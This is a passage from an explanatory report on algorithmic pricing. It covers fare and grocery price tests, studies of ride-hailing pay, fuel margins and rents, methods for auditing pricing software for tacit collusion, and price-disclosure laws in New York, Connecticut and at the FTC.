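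The fares also fit more than one pricing rule. Suppose an airline sells its first 40 seats at 80 and the rest at 120. A rival charges 80 until 60 days before departure and 120 after that, because late bookers will pay more. If the 40th seat on a flight sells 60 days before departure, the two rules give the same prices throughout. On a slower flight, with only 25 seats sold by that date, the first airline would still charge 80 while its rival would charge 120. An investigator could tell the rules apart by comparing many flights if she knew how many seats each had sold.

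The authority cares which rule an airline uses. When ACM (2025) launched the study, its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said algorithms might get better and better at estimating the most that consumers are willing to pay. His concern is about the software's purpose, which a list of fares doesn't reveal. Fares that rise because cheap seats have run out look much like fares that rise because the remaining customers are in a hurry.

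### Why passengers blame their own searches

Almost half of consumers (46 percent) believe that their earlier searches affect the price of a ticket, and a quarter believe that their device does. According to Metro, ACM found that neither currently has any influence and that airlines personalise fares only in loyalty programmes. *Kan ik een betere deal krijgen?* (2026), a report on the study by the Dutch current-affairs programme EenVandaag, quotes slightly more cautious wording, which mentions only a lack of evidence that tricks to get round dynamic prices work. The cautious wording seems safer, since a large study could still miss a small effect or a practice that a single airline uses occasionally.

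Passengers can easily come to believe that searching for a fare raises it, because they don't see the other reasons fares change. Suppose a passenger sees a fare of 120 on Monday and 140 on Tuesday. She knows that she searched in between, but not that other travellers bought the last seats at 120, or that a comparison site showed her an outdated fare on Monday. Blick lists both among the usual reasons for such increases. If 1,000 passengers search twice and the fare goes up for 300 of them, 300 people have had an experience that fits the belief, even if no search ever changed a price.

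Individual customers, like the hotel manager with her booking records, have nothing to compare their experience with. To tell whether searching for a fare on Monday changed the price on Tuesday, a passenger would need to know what the airline showed on Tuesday to someone who had not searched on Monday.

### Many people checking the same item at once

If two people look at the same product at the same moment and see different prices, demand, costs and stock can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both. The seller must be treating the two people, or the groups it has put them in, differently. Comparing prices simultaneously can therefore reveal this treatment when a year of collected prices might not.

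It is hard for outsiders to confirm whether prices are personalised. In an early attempt in 2014, the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had 50 volunteers look for personalised prices online and take screenshots. Different users saw different pages, but Bits of Freedom's *Personalisering van promotie tot prijs* (2016) leaves open whether this led to personalised prices.

A 2025 investigation of Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, got a much clearer result. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran it with the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) explains that volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart, selected the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. The researchers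 ran four tests this way in September 2025 and a fifth with everyone in a conference room in Washington. In total, 437 people submitted prices from two Target and three Safeway stores. The researchers removed incomplete or incorrect submissions and analysed the remaining 193.

Seventy-four percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and as much as 23 percent above it. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7 percent. At the Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper.

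Shoppers also fell into distinct groups. At the Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone was in one of seven groups, and all members of a group saw identical prices for every item. That would be hard to explain if software set a separate price for each person. It is consistent with Instacart's statement to the researchers that it randomly assigned customers to groups for price tests and used no personal or demographic data.

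The researchers checked this reply as far as they could by testing whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart predicted the prices. None made a statistically meaningful difference, which is reasonable evidence against large differences by income or race. However, about 39 usable submissions per store were too few to rule out small effects, and the researchers did not collect shopping history in the Safeway tests. Instacart could also have sorted people by something the researchers did not ask about.

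Investigators can close part of that gap with fictitious users. They create many accounts, randomly choose which ones will search for luxury goods for a week, and then have all of them check the price of the same item at once. Because the choice was random, a consistent price difference between the two groups must come from the searches. Italy's competition authority used fictitious users to test for personalised fares on flights to and from Sicily and Sardinia, and also asked the airlines about their algorithms, according to *Pricing Algorithms in Passenger Air Transport on Domestic Routes* (2026). The method works only for traits that an account can imitate, and a week of invented searches cannot reproduce ten years of purchases.

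Simultaneous price checks are much weaker evidence of who lost money. Groundwork Collaborative calculates that a 7 percent difference could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. A family would pay that much more than another only if it were assigned to a higher-priced group on almost every trip and the other were always assigned to a lower-priced one. If Instacart kept reassigning people at random, most families would pay more on some trips and less on others.

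Outsiders also can't tell from the screenshots which price was the normal one. For a box of crackers in Seattle, 62 percent of the volunteers saw $4.89, 22 percent saw $4.69, and 16 percent saw $4.31 or $3.99. Instacart said most customers see the standard price. If that was $4.89, the test mainly gave discounts to a minority, but if the grocer would otherwise have charged $4.31, the test raised the price for most people.

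Anyone who had looked only at the prices on Instacart might well have blamed Target for the price tests. Instacart said that ten retail partners ran tests on its platform, but Target said that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge for its own costs, and that it had been evaluating how large this charge should be.

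In a statement quoted by CBS (2025), Instacart said that the tests were "not dynamic pricing" because prices never changed in real time. This may well be true, since the volunteers compared the prices different people saw at a single moment, not over time. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart ended the programme on 22 December 2025.

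The volunteers had found a randomised pricing experiment, like the hotel manager's coin toss, but they saw only the prices, not the purchases.

### Records that workers and customers donate

A ride-hailing driver has a history of what she was paid for each trip, which neither a passenger nor a price collector can see. Researchers who study Uber have moved from watching the app to collecting these histories.

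In 2015 Chen, Mislove and Wilson published *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, an audit of surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high. They ran 43 imitation copies of the passenger app across downtown San Francisco and midtown Manhattan and collected four weeks of data. From this they worked out the boundaries of Uber's surge areas and how often it updated the prices. They also found that passengers standing in the same place could briefly get different surge prices. A software bug that sent some phones outdated numbers caused these differences, although they looked like personalised pricing. Investigators who check prices simultaneously can therefore prove that they differ but still misidentify the cause.

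The copied apps could not show what drivers earned. Binns, Stein and colleagues, in research led by the University of Oxford, studied pay by working with drivers and union organisers in Britain, where people have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers, from before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing. After the change, pay was lower, less predictable and more unequal between drivers, and they spent more time waiting for jobs. Uber's share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 percent.

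These records show fairly well what happened to the drivers who took part. It is harder to tell whether dynamic pricing caused all of it, because the researchers had no group of similar drivers who stayed on the old system. An increase in the number of drivers could also lower pay. Suppose a driver earns 30 for every hour with a passenger and has one for 40 minutes of each hour she works, so she makes 20 an hour. If more drivers join and she has a passenger for only 36 minutes, she makes 18, a tenth less, although the company has not changed its pay rates.

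The company's share of the fare is more convincing evidence that the pay policy changed. If a passenger pays 20 and the driver gets 14.20 instead of 15, longer waiting times don't explain the 0.80 difference. A different mix of trips could explain some of it, for instance if the company takes a larger share of the fare on short trips and drivers now get more of those trips. With trip-level records, researchers can check this by comparing trips of similar length.

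Volunteers may also differ from other drivers, since those who feel badly treated probably have more reason to request their data. Comparing each driver with herself over time removes the effect of any permanent difference, such as working in a busier part of town, but it doesn't help if the drivers who lost the most from the change were also the most likely to take part.

A driver's own records rarely explain why she missed a particular trip. In the earlier ride-matching example, Anna lost the airport trip because Ben's score for the alternative was so low. Her data would include her own trips and perhaps her location, but not Ben's score. If Ben donated his data too, the researchers would learn where he was, but they would still need the company's formula and the positions of everyone else nearby.

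### Comparing markets before and after adoption

Researchers can estimate how pricing software affects a market by comparing firms that adopted it with firms that didn't. Suppose hotels that bought the software raised their average price from 120 to 150, while hotels without it went from 120 to 140 over the same period. A before-and-after comparison of the adopters gives an effect of 30, but subtracting the increase of 20 at the other hotels leaves 10. The Zara study used this method, called difference-in-differences, which assumes that both groups' prices would have risen by the same amount without the software.

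That assumption fails if hotels buy the software when they expect business to improve. A hotel might buy it after hearing about a new conference centre next door, but it would have raised its prices anyway. Interference can also distort the comparison. In the two-hotel town, a hotel's best price rises by 0.2 for each unit increase in its rival's price. If the software raises one hotel's price by 30, the rival without it will add about 6, and comparing the two gives an effect of only 24. As with experiments, comparing whole towns is better.

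Software can also raise average prices by helping each firm adjust its prices to demand. Suppose both hotels used to charge 120 all year because nobody had time to change the prices. In a boom, when demand is high enough for the competitive price to be 160, they filled up at 120 and turned guests away. In a slump, when the 96 in their demand formula falls to 80, the competitive price is 100, so 120 was too high. If the two periods last equally long, software that charges the competitive price in each raises the average from 120 to 130 without any coordination. So an increase in the average price doesn't show that competition has weakened. A price increase during the slump would be more suspicious, because hotels that priced jointly would charge about 133 in a slump.

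#### German petrol stations

German petrol stations have to report every price change to the authorities, so researchers have unusually detailed price data, but they don't know which stations use pricing software. In the 2020 working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market*, Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred this from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. If at least two of these shifts happened at about the same time, they treated the station as having adopted the software. Many stations met this test in 2017, when the software became widely available.

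Stations might have adopted the software because of local conditions that also affected their margins. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable: how widely the station's brand had adopted the software elsewhere. A decision at a brand's headquarters makes a station more likely to adopt, but it probably has little to do with demand near that station. The method would still fail if brands introduced the software together with something else that raised margins, such as a national advertising campaign.

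Margins rose by about 9 percent on average at adopting stations that had competitors nearby. Stations without local competition had no such increase. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 28 percent when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

Efficiency alone does not easily explain this pattern. If the software raised earnings only by forecasting demand better, it should also have helped stations with no rivals and stations whose rivals still set prices by hand. Earnings rose only when both competing stations adopted the software, which suggests that it changed how they competed.

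The evidence doesn't show how this happened. Tacit collusion would fit, but so might the faulty demand models that Baek and colleagues studied, which involve no punishment. Slow learning might explain the year's delay, but station managers may also have needed time to trust the software and remove their own limits on it. And since the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, they may have misclassified some stations, for example where a new manager started changing prices more often.

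#### Rental software

Calder-Wang and Kim had better information on adoption for apartments in the United States. For *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, first circulated in 2023, they collected data on when property management companies began using rent-setting software. By 2019, at least 25 percent of the buildings in their data, with 34 percent of the apartments, were using it.

The study found clear signs of the efficiency explanation. Buildings with the software responded more to economic conditions than other buildings in the same market, raising rents in booms and lowering them in busts. With data from only a boom, researchers would have found higher rents and could easily have mistaken this for coordination.

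To test for coordination as well, the researchers modelled how renters choose apartments and checked whether the rents fitted better with each landlord maximising its own profit or with landlords that used the same software maximising their joint profit. In the two-hotel town, for example, competing hotels would charge 160 and still have empty rooms only if the cost of providing a room had jumped to 64. An investigator who knows that wages and laundry bills have hardly changed will find joint pricing more plausible.

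Calder-Wang and Kim's test favoured joint pricing, and they estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. This figure is an average from a model, so a tenant can't use it to work out whether her own rent went up because of coordination, a new bus route or a renovated lobby.

The estimate also depends on how accurately the researchers model renters' behavior. If renters are less sensitive to price than the researchers estimated, competing landlords would charge more than the model predicts, and the researchers would wrongly attribute some of the difference to coordination. Knowing the landlords' actual costs and the objective written into the software would help a lot in determining how much is due to coordination, but outsiders don't have this information.

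## What can an auditor with access to the system test?

An auditor with access to a firm's pricing system may be able to read its transaction logs, query a frozen copy of its pricing policy, or retrain the software. The logs show what the software did in situations that occurred. Querying the frozen copy also shows what it would charge in situations that never arose. Retraining shows whether the software could have learned to earn the firm more against the same rivals.

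Source code is often less useful than any of these. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) points out that expert review of the code is costly and can leak trade secrets, and proposes a test that needs only logs.

### Checking the logs for missed profit

Suppose a shop charges 2 and sells 10 units a day, and would have sold 15 at 1.80. If each unit costs 1, the shop earned 10 a day when it could have earned 12, so it fails the test. If each unit costs 1.50, it earned 5 and would have earned only 4.50 at the lower price, so it passes. The result changes at a unit cost of 1.40, where both prices earn 6.

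The test measures calibrated regret, which is the extra profit per round that the seller would have earned under the best rule for replacing its prices:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round t, c is the cost of a unit, and xₜ(p) is the number of units the seller would have sold at price p in that round, with its rivals' prices unchanged. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price, for example 128 wherever the seller charged 160.

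A seller that competes should have little regret, because it already charges the price that earns it the most given what its rivals charge. In the two-hotel town, where rooms cost nothing to provide, neither hotel could earn more by changing its price when both charge 120. When both charge 160, a hotel would earn another 512 a night by charging 128 instead. Software makes mistakes while it learns, so Hartline and colleagues require only that regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Known algorithms achieve this whatever their rivals do, so a firm can comply without anyone else's cooperation.

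The replacement rule has to treat each price separately. Suppose a hotel sells 60 − 0.5p rooms at price p on quiet nights and charges the best price, 60, for a revenue of 1,800. On busy nights it sells 128 − 0.5p rooms and charges 160, earning 7,680, although 128 would earn 8,192. If the auditor compared these prices only with a single price for every night, the hotel would pass, because it earns 9,480 over one quiet and one busy night, while the best single price, 94, would earn 8,836. Calibrated regret reveals the overpricing on busy nights because the rule can change 160 to 128 and leave 60 alone.

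The audit is stricter than current American law. A hotel fails the audit if it keeps its price at 160 only because its rival would punish a cut, since the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed. Courts have lacked a workable remedy for tacit collusion, and the audit offers one by giving firms a measurable standard to meet.

But a hotel also fails the audit if its software stopped experimenting too early or has a faulty demand model. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good algorithms are available and a firm has no sensible reason to use a bad one. That may justify the rule, but a failed audit doesn't explain why the price was high.

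### What the logs must contain

For each round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold, and the software's probability of choosing each possible price. The auditor can then estimate sales at other prices by reweighting, as Bottou and colleagues did with Bing's adverts. The original audit worked only if every possible price had a nonzero probability in every round.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement. For any price the software never tried, the audit assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. These are the sales at the nearest lower price the software did try, since a higher price can't attract more buyers. If the software tried no lower price, the audit assumes the maximum possible sales.

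This puts the burden of proof on the firm. Suppose both hotels charge 120, the competitive price, and one of them occasionally tries 110 and 130. It sells 60 rooms at 120 and 65 at 110. The auditor has no data for 119 and so assumes that the hotel would sell 65 rooms at that price too, which would bring in 7,735 instead of the 7,200 it earns at 120. At 109, the auditor has to assume that the hotel would fill all 80 rooms, for a revenue of 8,720. The hotel therefore fails the test even though its pricing is competitive. To pass, it would have to try prices that are closer together and go as low as 90, where even a full hotel brings in no more than 7,200.

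The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose a seller uses ten price levels, gives each at least a 5 percent chance, and may have regret of up to 5 percent of the highest possible revenue. Under the formula in the 2025 paper, 95 percent confidence then requires about 290 million rounds. This figure covers the worst case, and fewer rounds may often be enough, but a hotel that sets one price a night could never produce close to 290 million. Hartline and colleagues recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

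If a firm didn't record the probabilities, the auditor can approximate them by counting how often each price appeared within a short period. This works only if the software changes its behaviour slowly.

### When the auditor doesn't know the costs

An auditor who knows only a range for the seller's cost has to use whichever cost in that range gives the lowest regret. In the two-hotel town, an auditor who believed that a room might cost a hotel 64 would pass both hotels if they charged 160.

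Simulations in the 2025 paper show that this can happen without anyone lying. Two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost of 0.1, but at about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor found 0.3 plausible. The software had used the correct cost throughout. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market and requiring third-party pricing software to log the costs its users enter.

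Small amounts of regret are also hard to detect. In the earlier example of high prices without threats, one hotel always charges 125 and the other's algorithm learns to charge 121. The algorithm has no regret, but the first hotel does, because it could earn about 12 more a night by charging roughly 120. It should therefore fail the test, as the 2025 paper argues for such cases in general. But 12 is less than 0.2 percent of its revenue, and normal variation in bookings could easily hide that.

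Regret also describes only the period that the logs cover. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the seller passes the audit, and they argue that the seller should pass. A manager who wants to know what her software would do next month needs to examine the policy itself.

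Testing firms one at a time can miss profitable dependence between them, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. An auditor therefore also needs records from several firms for the same period.

### Mapping a frozen policy

With a frozen copy of each seller's policy, an auditor can find out what every seller would charge after any combination of recent prices. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026), a preliminary draft, turns these results into a map. Each point is a state, such as last night's pair of prices, with one arrow to the state that the policies would produce next.

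The smallest example has two sellers, who each choose one of three prices. The low price is the competitive benchmark, the high price maximises joint profit, and the middle price is halfway between them. This gives nine possible pairs of prices.

In a competitive graph, all nine arrows lead to the state where both sellers charge the low price, so they charge it whatever happened last time. In a collusive graph, the state where both charge the high price leads to itself. If only one of them then cuts its price, both charge the low price next and return to the high price after that. The same happens from every other state except the one where both already charge the low price, so seven of the nine states lead to low prices for both.

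The state, or cycle of states, in which the sellers end up is called the attractor. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure two main features of the map:

- Maximum betweenness measures how strongly the routes to the attractor pass through one bottleneck. For each state outside the attractor, the auditor counts the states whose route passes through it, including itself, and takes the largest count. It is 1 in the competitive graph and 8 in the collusive one, where every route passes through the state with two low prices.
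- Attractor in-degree is the number of arrows that lead directly into the attractor, averaged over its states if it has several. It is 9 in the competitive graph and 2 in the collusive one.

The small game has 101 known equilibria. Maximum betweenness was 1 in all 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn classed as competitive, and at least 5 in all 25 with full collusion. The other 48 settled at the middle price.

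They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 prices, much like those of Calvano and colleagues, and varied how much weight the sellers gave to future profit. Across all pairs, the profit gain had a correlation of 0.67 with maximum betweenness, −0.67 with attractor in-degree, and 0.57 with the average number of steps back to the attractor. Among the sellers that gave future profit the most weight, the pairs that captured over 80 percent of the extra profit had a median betweenness of 223 out of a possible 224, so nearly every route passed through a single state.

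Some of the overall correlation arises because the sample mixes patient sellers, which tend to charge more, with impatient ones. But the correlations were still 0.73 and −0.56 among the most patient sellers. The map is therefore useful for choosing which systems to investigate, although a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in profit gains unexplained. Eschenbaum and Meylahn don't propose a cutoff, and they warn that a bottleneck may reflect an operational constraint or an arbitrary response in a state that rarely occurred during training.

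### What the map leaves out

The auditor can calculate these measures without knowing costs, demand or competitive prices. The measures depend only on the arrows, so the map for two hotels that always charge 160, whatever happened the night before, has the same shape as the map for two hotels that always charge 120.

The measures can also miss high prices sustained by the threat of permanent punishment. Suppose both sellers use a grim trigger, so any departure from the high price leads to low prices forever. The state with two high prices leads only to itself, and the other eight lead to low prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn calculate their measures on the largest connected part of the map, which here contains only those eight states. The sellers could charge the high price every night and the map would still look competitive. Of the 28 equilibria in the competitive class, 27 contained such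 a threat.

Learned policies rarely have this form. In 97.7 percent of the 1,800 simulations, the sellers' prices led to the same attractor as the largest part of the map. An auditor can check directly whether current prices do so by following the arrows from them.

Adding prices to the map would solve part of the problem. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, Zhou's *Beyond Price Traces* (2026) classifies attractors by their price level and by how many states lead to them, and studies ways to remove the high-priced ones. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes a similar score. Policies that lead to 160 from nearly every starting point would score much higher than policies that lead there from only a few. But the auditor would have to know the competitive and joint-profit prices, which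 Eschenbaum and Meylahn's measures don't require. A permanent threat would still get little weight, because few states lead to the high price.

Even a map with a clear bottleneck doesn't show that price cuts are unprofitable. Suppose the two hotels follow the collusive graph with prices of 120, 140 and 160. A hotel that cuts its price from 160 to 120 sells 68 rooms and earns 8,160, which is 480 more than usual. The next night both hotels charge 120 as punishment, and it earns 480 less than usual. Both then return to 160. The punishment only cancels the earlier gain, so a hotel that values tomorrow's profit even slightly less than today's still benefits from the cut.

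### Finding the best plan against a frozen rival

An auditor who also knows demand and costs can compute the most profitable response to a rival's frozen policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) did this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* for 1,024 pairs of sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. They first repeated the forced-deviation test. As before, the one-period price cut usually lost money, here in 92 percent of pairs.

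They then let one seller plan all its later prices too, taking the rival's reactions into account. The best plan raised its discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. At least one seller could gain in all but one pair.

The two results are compatible because a seller's own software can make a price cut look less profitable than it could be. Suppose a hotel cuts its price from 160 to 128 for one night and gains 512. Its rival charges 120 the next night and then returns to 160. The hotel's own software sets a poor price in this unfamiliar situation, charging 80 on the second night. That earns 6,400, which is 1,280 less than usual, so the cut seems to have lost the hotel 768 overall. Had the hotel charged 120 on the second night, it would have lost only 480 that night and gained 32 overall.

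This weakens the case for calling the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiment genuine collusion. Calvano and colleagues reported that sellers lost an average of only 0.2 percent by not making the best reply, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as covering only a single price change, after which the seller returns to its usual strategy. The rivals' reactions deter simple price cuts, but not cuts by a seller that has learned how to follow them up, which the software never did.

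The size of the gain depends partly on training. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs until their policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the average gain was 10.4 percent. The gain therefore persisted, though five pairs are too few to estimate it precisely.

Their audit also includes a control that earlier tests lacked. They filled sellers' tables with random numbers, so the sellers had learned nothing, and forced one seller to change its price. Prices still returned to their earlier level in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained sellers. In 89 percent of the trained pairs, all 225 states led to the same attractor, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance, including a price rise. These results support den Boer and colleagues' objection to treating a recovery as evidence of punishment.

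The software's limits do not explain the lack of real deterrence, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishing strategies by hand and fitted them into tables of the same size. When they matched the trained sellers with a grim-trigger opponent, 77 percent undercut it within four periods and never restored the high price.

### Retraining one seller

An auditor who can retrain the software can test for collusion without calculating the best plan. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) freezes one seller's policy and makes the other start exploring again from scratch. Courthoud takes it as a sign of collusion if the retrained seller finds a strategy that earns more than before, because it should find nothing better if its rival was already charging the competitive price.

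Suppose the rival in the two-hotel town has a frozen policy of charging 160 every night. The retrained hotel learns to charge 128 and earns 8,192 instead of 7,680. If the rival always charges 120 instead, the hotel tries other prices, finds that 120 is best, and earns 7,200 as before.

Courthoud developed the test after finding that an auditor can't rely on a list of the software's inputs. Courthoud trained sellers that could see only their own last price, so they could not punish a rival for cutting its price. They still settled closer to the joint-profit price than to the competitive one, so a rule against using rivals' past prices would not have prevented this. When Courthoud forced one seller to cut its price, the rival did not react. The seller that had made the cut lowered its price further before returning to the old level, and its later losses kept it from learning that the original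 cut was profitable. An auditor who checked only for retaliation by the rival would have missed this pattern.

Retraining increased profits in this market and also when sellers could see each other's prices. It made no difference when the rival always charged the competitive price. But that last check is fairly easy to pass, because a fixed price leaves nothing to exploit. Software that has learned to compete may still react oddly to unusual prices, and a retrained seller might profit from those reactions, so the test could flag sellers that normally compete.

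Courthoud shows that a seller could profit by exploiting its rival's learned policy, and so do Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Courthoud takes this as a sign of collusion, because competitive prices could not be exploited. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the punishment doesn't work. The disagreement is mainly about the meaning of "collusion". In practice, retraining detects high prices that a better strategy would undermine. It would find nothing if the rival's threats made every price cut unprofitable.

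Courthoud acknowledges that retraining a live system is too expensive in practice. The sellers in the simulations needed 500,000 to 1.5 million periods to settle. A shop that changed its price every minute would take almost a year to reach 500,000 periods. During that time it would charge many bad prices, and its rivals would have to stop learning.

Courthoud therefore also tries retraining on one firm's past data. The data from the software's earlier experiments include the profit that followed each price in each situation and the rival's next move, and the auditor trains a new policy on the most recent examples. In the collusive markets, the new policy chose more competitive prices. But when sellers could see each other's prices, its profits were not significantly higher, possibly because it had adapted too closely to a few past observations. This version is much cheaper, but a new policy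 that doesn't clearly raise profits is weak evidence that the old one was collusive.

### The same price under three tests

The tests give different results because each holds something different fixed. The regret audit holds the rival's prices fixed, while retraining holds its policy fixed and lets its prices respond. The map ignores profits altogether. Suppose an auditor who knows the hotels' costs applies all three tests to two hotels that both charge 160:

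| Why both hotels charge 160 | Regret audit | Map of the policies | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room costs 64, so 160 is the competitive price | Pass | Looks competitive | No gain |
| Each hotel charges 160 whatever its rival does | Fail | Looks competitive | Gain |
| Any price cut leads to 120 forever | Fail | Looks competitive | No gain |
| A price cut leads to a costly price war and then back to 160 | Fail | Looks collusive | No gain |

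No single test separates all four causes, but each produces a different combination of test results. However, hotels that keep charging 160 because of a faulty demand model would get the same results as hotels that charge 160 regardless of what their rivals do, so the auditor would also have to examine the demand model.

Many of the Q-learning pairs in these studies would probably fail the regret audit and have a map that looks collusive, yet still show a gain from retraining. The algorithms react to a rival's price cuts, but not well enough to make every cut unprofitable.

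### From simulated sellers to live markets

An authority could get badly misleading results if it tested one firm's software in a laboratory against a standard opponent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's frozen sellers charged prices about 67 percent of the way from the competitive to the joint-profit level when they faced the partners they had trained with. The average was about 16 percent against nine scripted opponents and about 13 percent against sellers trained in other simulations. A laboratory test would therefore show fairly competitive prices for software that charges much more in its own market. The auditor has to freeze the rivals' actual policies and test them together.

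*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) found that learned collusion consistently broke down outside the setting in which the sellers had trained. The collusion could survive a change of rival if the sellers' strategies were restricted, because the sellers then adapted less closely to one particular opponent. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the restriction let each seller see only its own last price, as in Courthoud's market. Firms that coordinate the design of their software could therefore make high prices more durable, so an auditor should also find out who designed the software and what software the rivals use.

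If collusion breaks down when sellers face new rivals, the breakdown may not last in a live market either. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their sellers, the sellers kept learning and recovered part of their lost profit. A map drawn just after a new hotel opened could look competitive but look collusive if redrawn a year later.

The simulations also differ from real markets in ways that affect how high prices rise. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, note that existing studies often rely on very long learning periods and on sellers with identical settings and market conditions. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without giving the sellers more time to learn, average prices fell from 64 to 23 percent of the way to the joint-profit level.

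Mapping a realistic policy can also take too many questions. Two hotels with 15 prices each have 225 possible price pairs. If the price also depends on the number of rooms left, from 0 to 80, and the number of days until the stay, from 1 to 90, there are more than 1.6 million situations, even if only one hotel's remaining rooms count. An auditor could ask about a sample of them, but might miss the few in which the software punishes its rival. Software that chooses prices partly at random has several possible next states for each situation, so the map must show the probability of each one instead of a single arrow. Eschenbaum and Meylahn have not tested their measures on such policies, on markets with more than two firms or on deployed systems.

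Software could also behave differently when it detects a test. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that a firm might hide collusive behaviour when its software is tested on simulated inputs. Eschenbaum and Meylahn say the authority must verify that the policy it examines is the one in use.

An auditor could check a frozen copy of a pricing policy more easily by comparing its output with logged prices. Suppose a hotel stores a dated copy of its policy whenever the software updates it, along with every input the software received before setting each price. The auditor can give the June copy the inputs recorded on a Saturday in June. If the copy returns 140 and the log shows 160, then the copy is not the policy that was running, the record is incomplete, or someone changed the price afterwards. If the copy returns 160 and also matches the log on hundreds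 of other nights, the auditor has good reason to trust it when testing what the hotel would have charged in other situations.

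## What must firms disclose about automated pricing, and to whom?

An auditor can test a hotel's stored pricing policy only if the hotel hands it over. Most disclosure rules require much less, and what they require depends on who is asking. A guest may get a one-line notice, and a driver may get the main factors behind her pay, both of which describe how the software works. A regulator may get the firm's own experiments, which can show how a price affected sales. A court may get the firm's internal emails, which can help explain why rivals' prices ended up where they did.

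### Customers

Since 10 November 2025, New York has required sellers whose algorithms use a consumer's personal data to set a price to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" at or near that price (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*). The law exempts insurers and many financial firms. It also doesn't count a passenger's location as personal data if a ride-hailing company uses it only to calculate the trip's distance and duration. A hotel that charges everyone 160 because of a festival needs no notice, even if it uses complicated software to set the price.

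Suppose the hotel's usual price is 140. It charges one guest 130 because she has stayed there before, and another 170 because her searches suggest she is travelling to a funeral. Both see the same notice, and neither learns which data the hotel used or whether the data raised or lowered her price. At most, the notice gives them a reason to investigate, for example by asking a friend to look up the same room at the same moment.

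The law's effect on randomised price tests like Instacart's is less clear. If software randomly assigns each account to a price group and uses nothing else about the customer, the seller could argue that it isn't using personal data. But the group number is linked to an account, and the law defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a consumer or device.

The state's attorney general enforces the law, first by sending the seller a letter with a deadline for fixing the violation. If the seller ignores the letter, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. Violations are hard to find, because a site that personalises prices and omits the notice looks just like a site that doesn't personalise them.

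Connecticut will require a more informative notice from July 2027. According to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, the state will ban most personalised pricing by retailers and delivery services. Other firms that use personalised pricing online will generally have to display "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", unless the price is discounted or a bona fide market price.

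Whether data "increased" a price depends on what the firm would have charged without the data, which may not be obvious. The hotel could delete the second guest's data and run its software again. If the software charges unknown guests 175, because they tend to book late, then her data lowered the price from 175 to 170. But if the hotel compares her price with the 140 it would charge everyone without personal data about anyone, her data raised it by 30. A firm might also set a list price of 200 that nobody pays and describe every personalised price as a discount, so much will depend on how strictly the state interprets its exceptions.

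The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, wants sellers to explain more than either notice does. Its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) says that where customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same price, a seller should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for personalising it, and the types of data used. Telling a customer that a price is "specially selected" for her would probably be misleading. It would probably be enough to tell her that the price reflects an estimate of what she is willing to pay, based on her past purchases from the same account, if that is complete and true.

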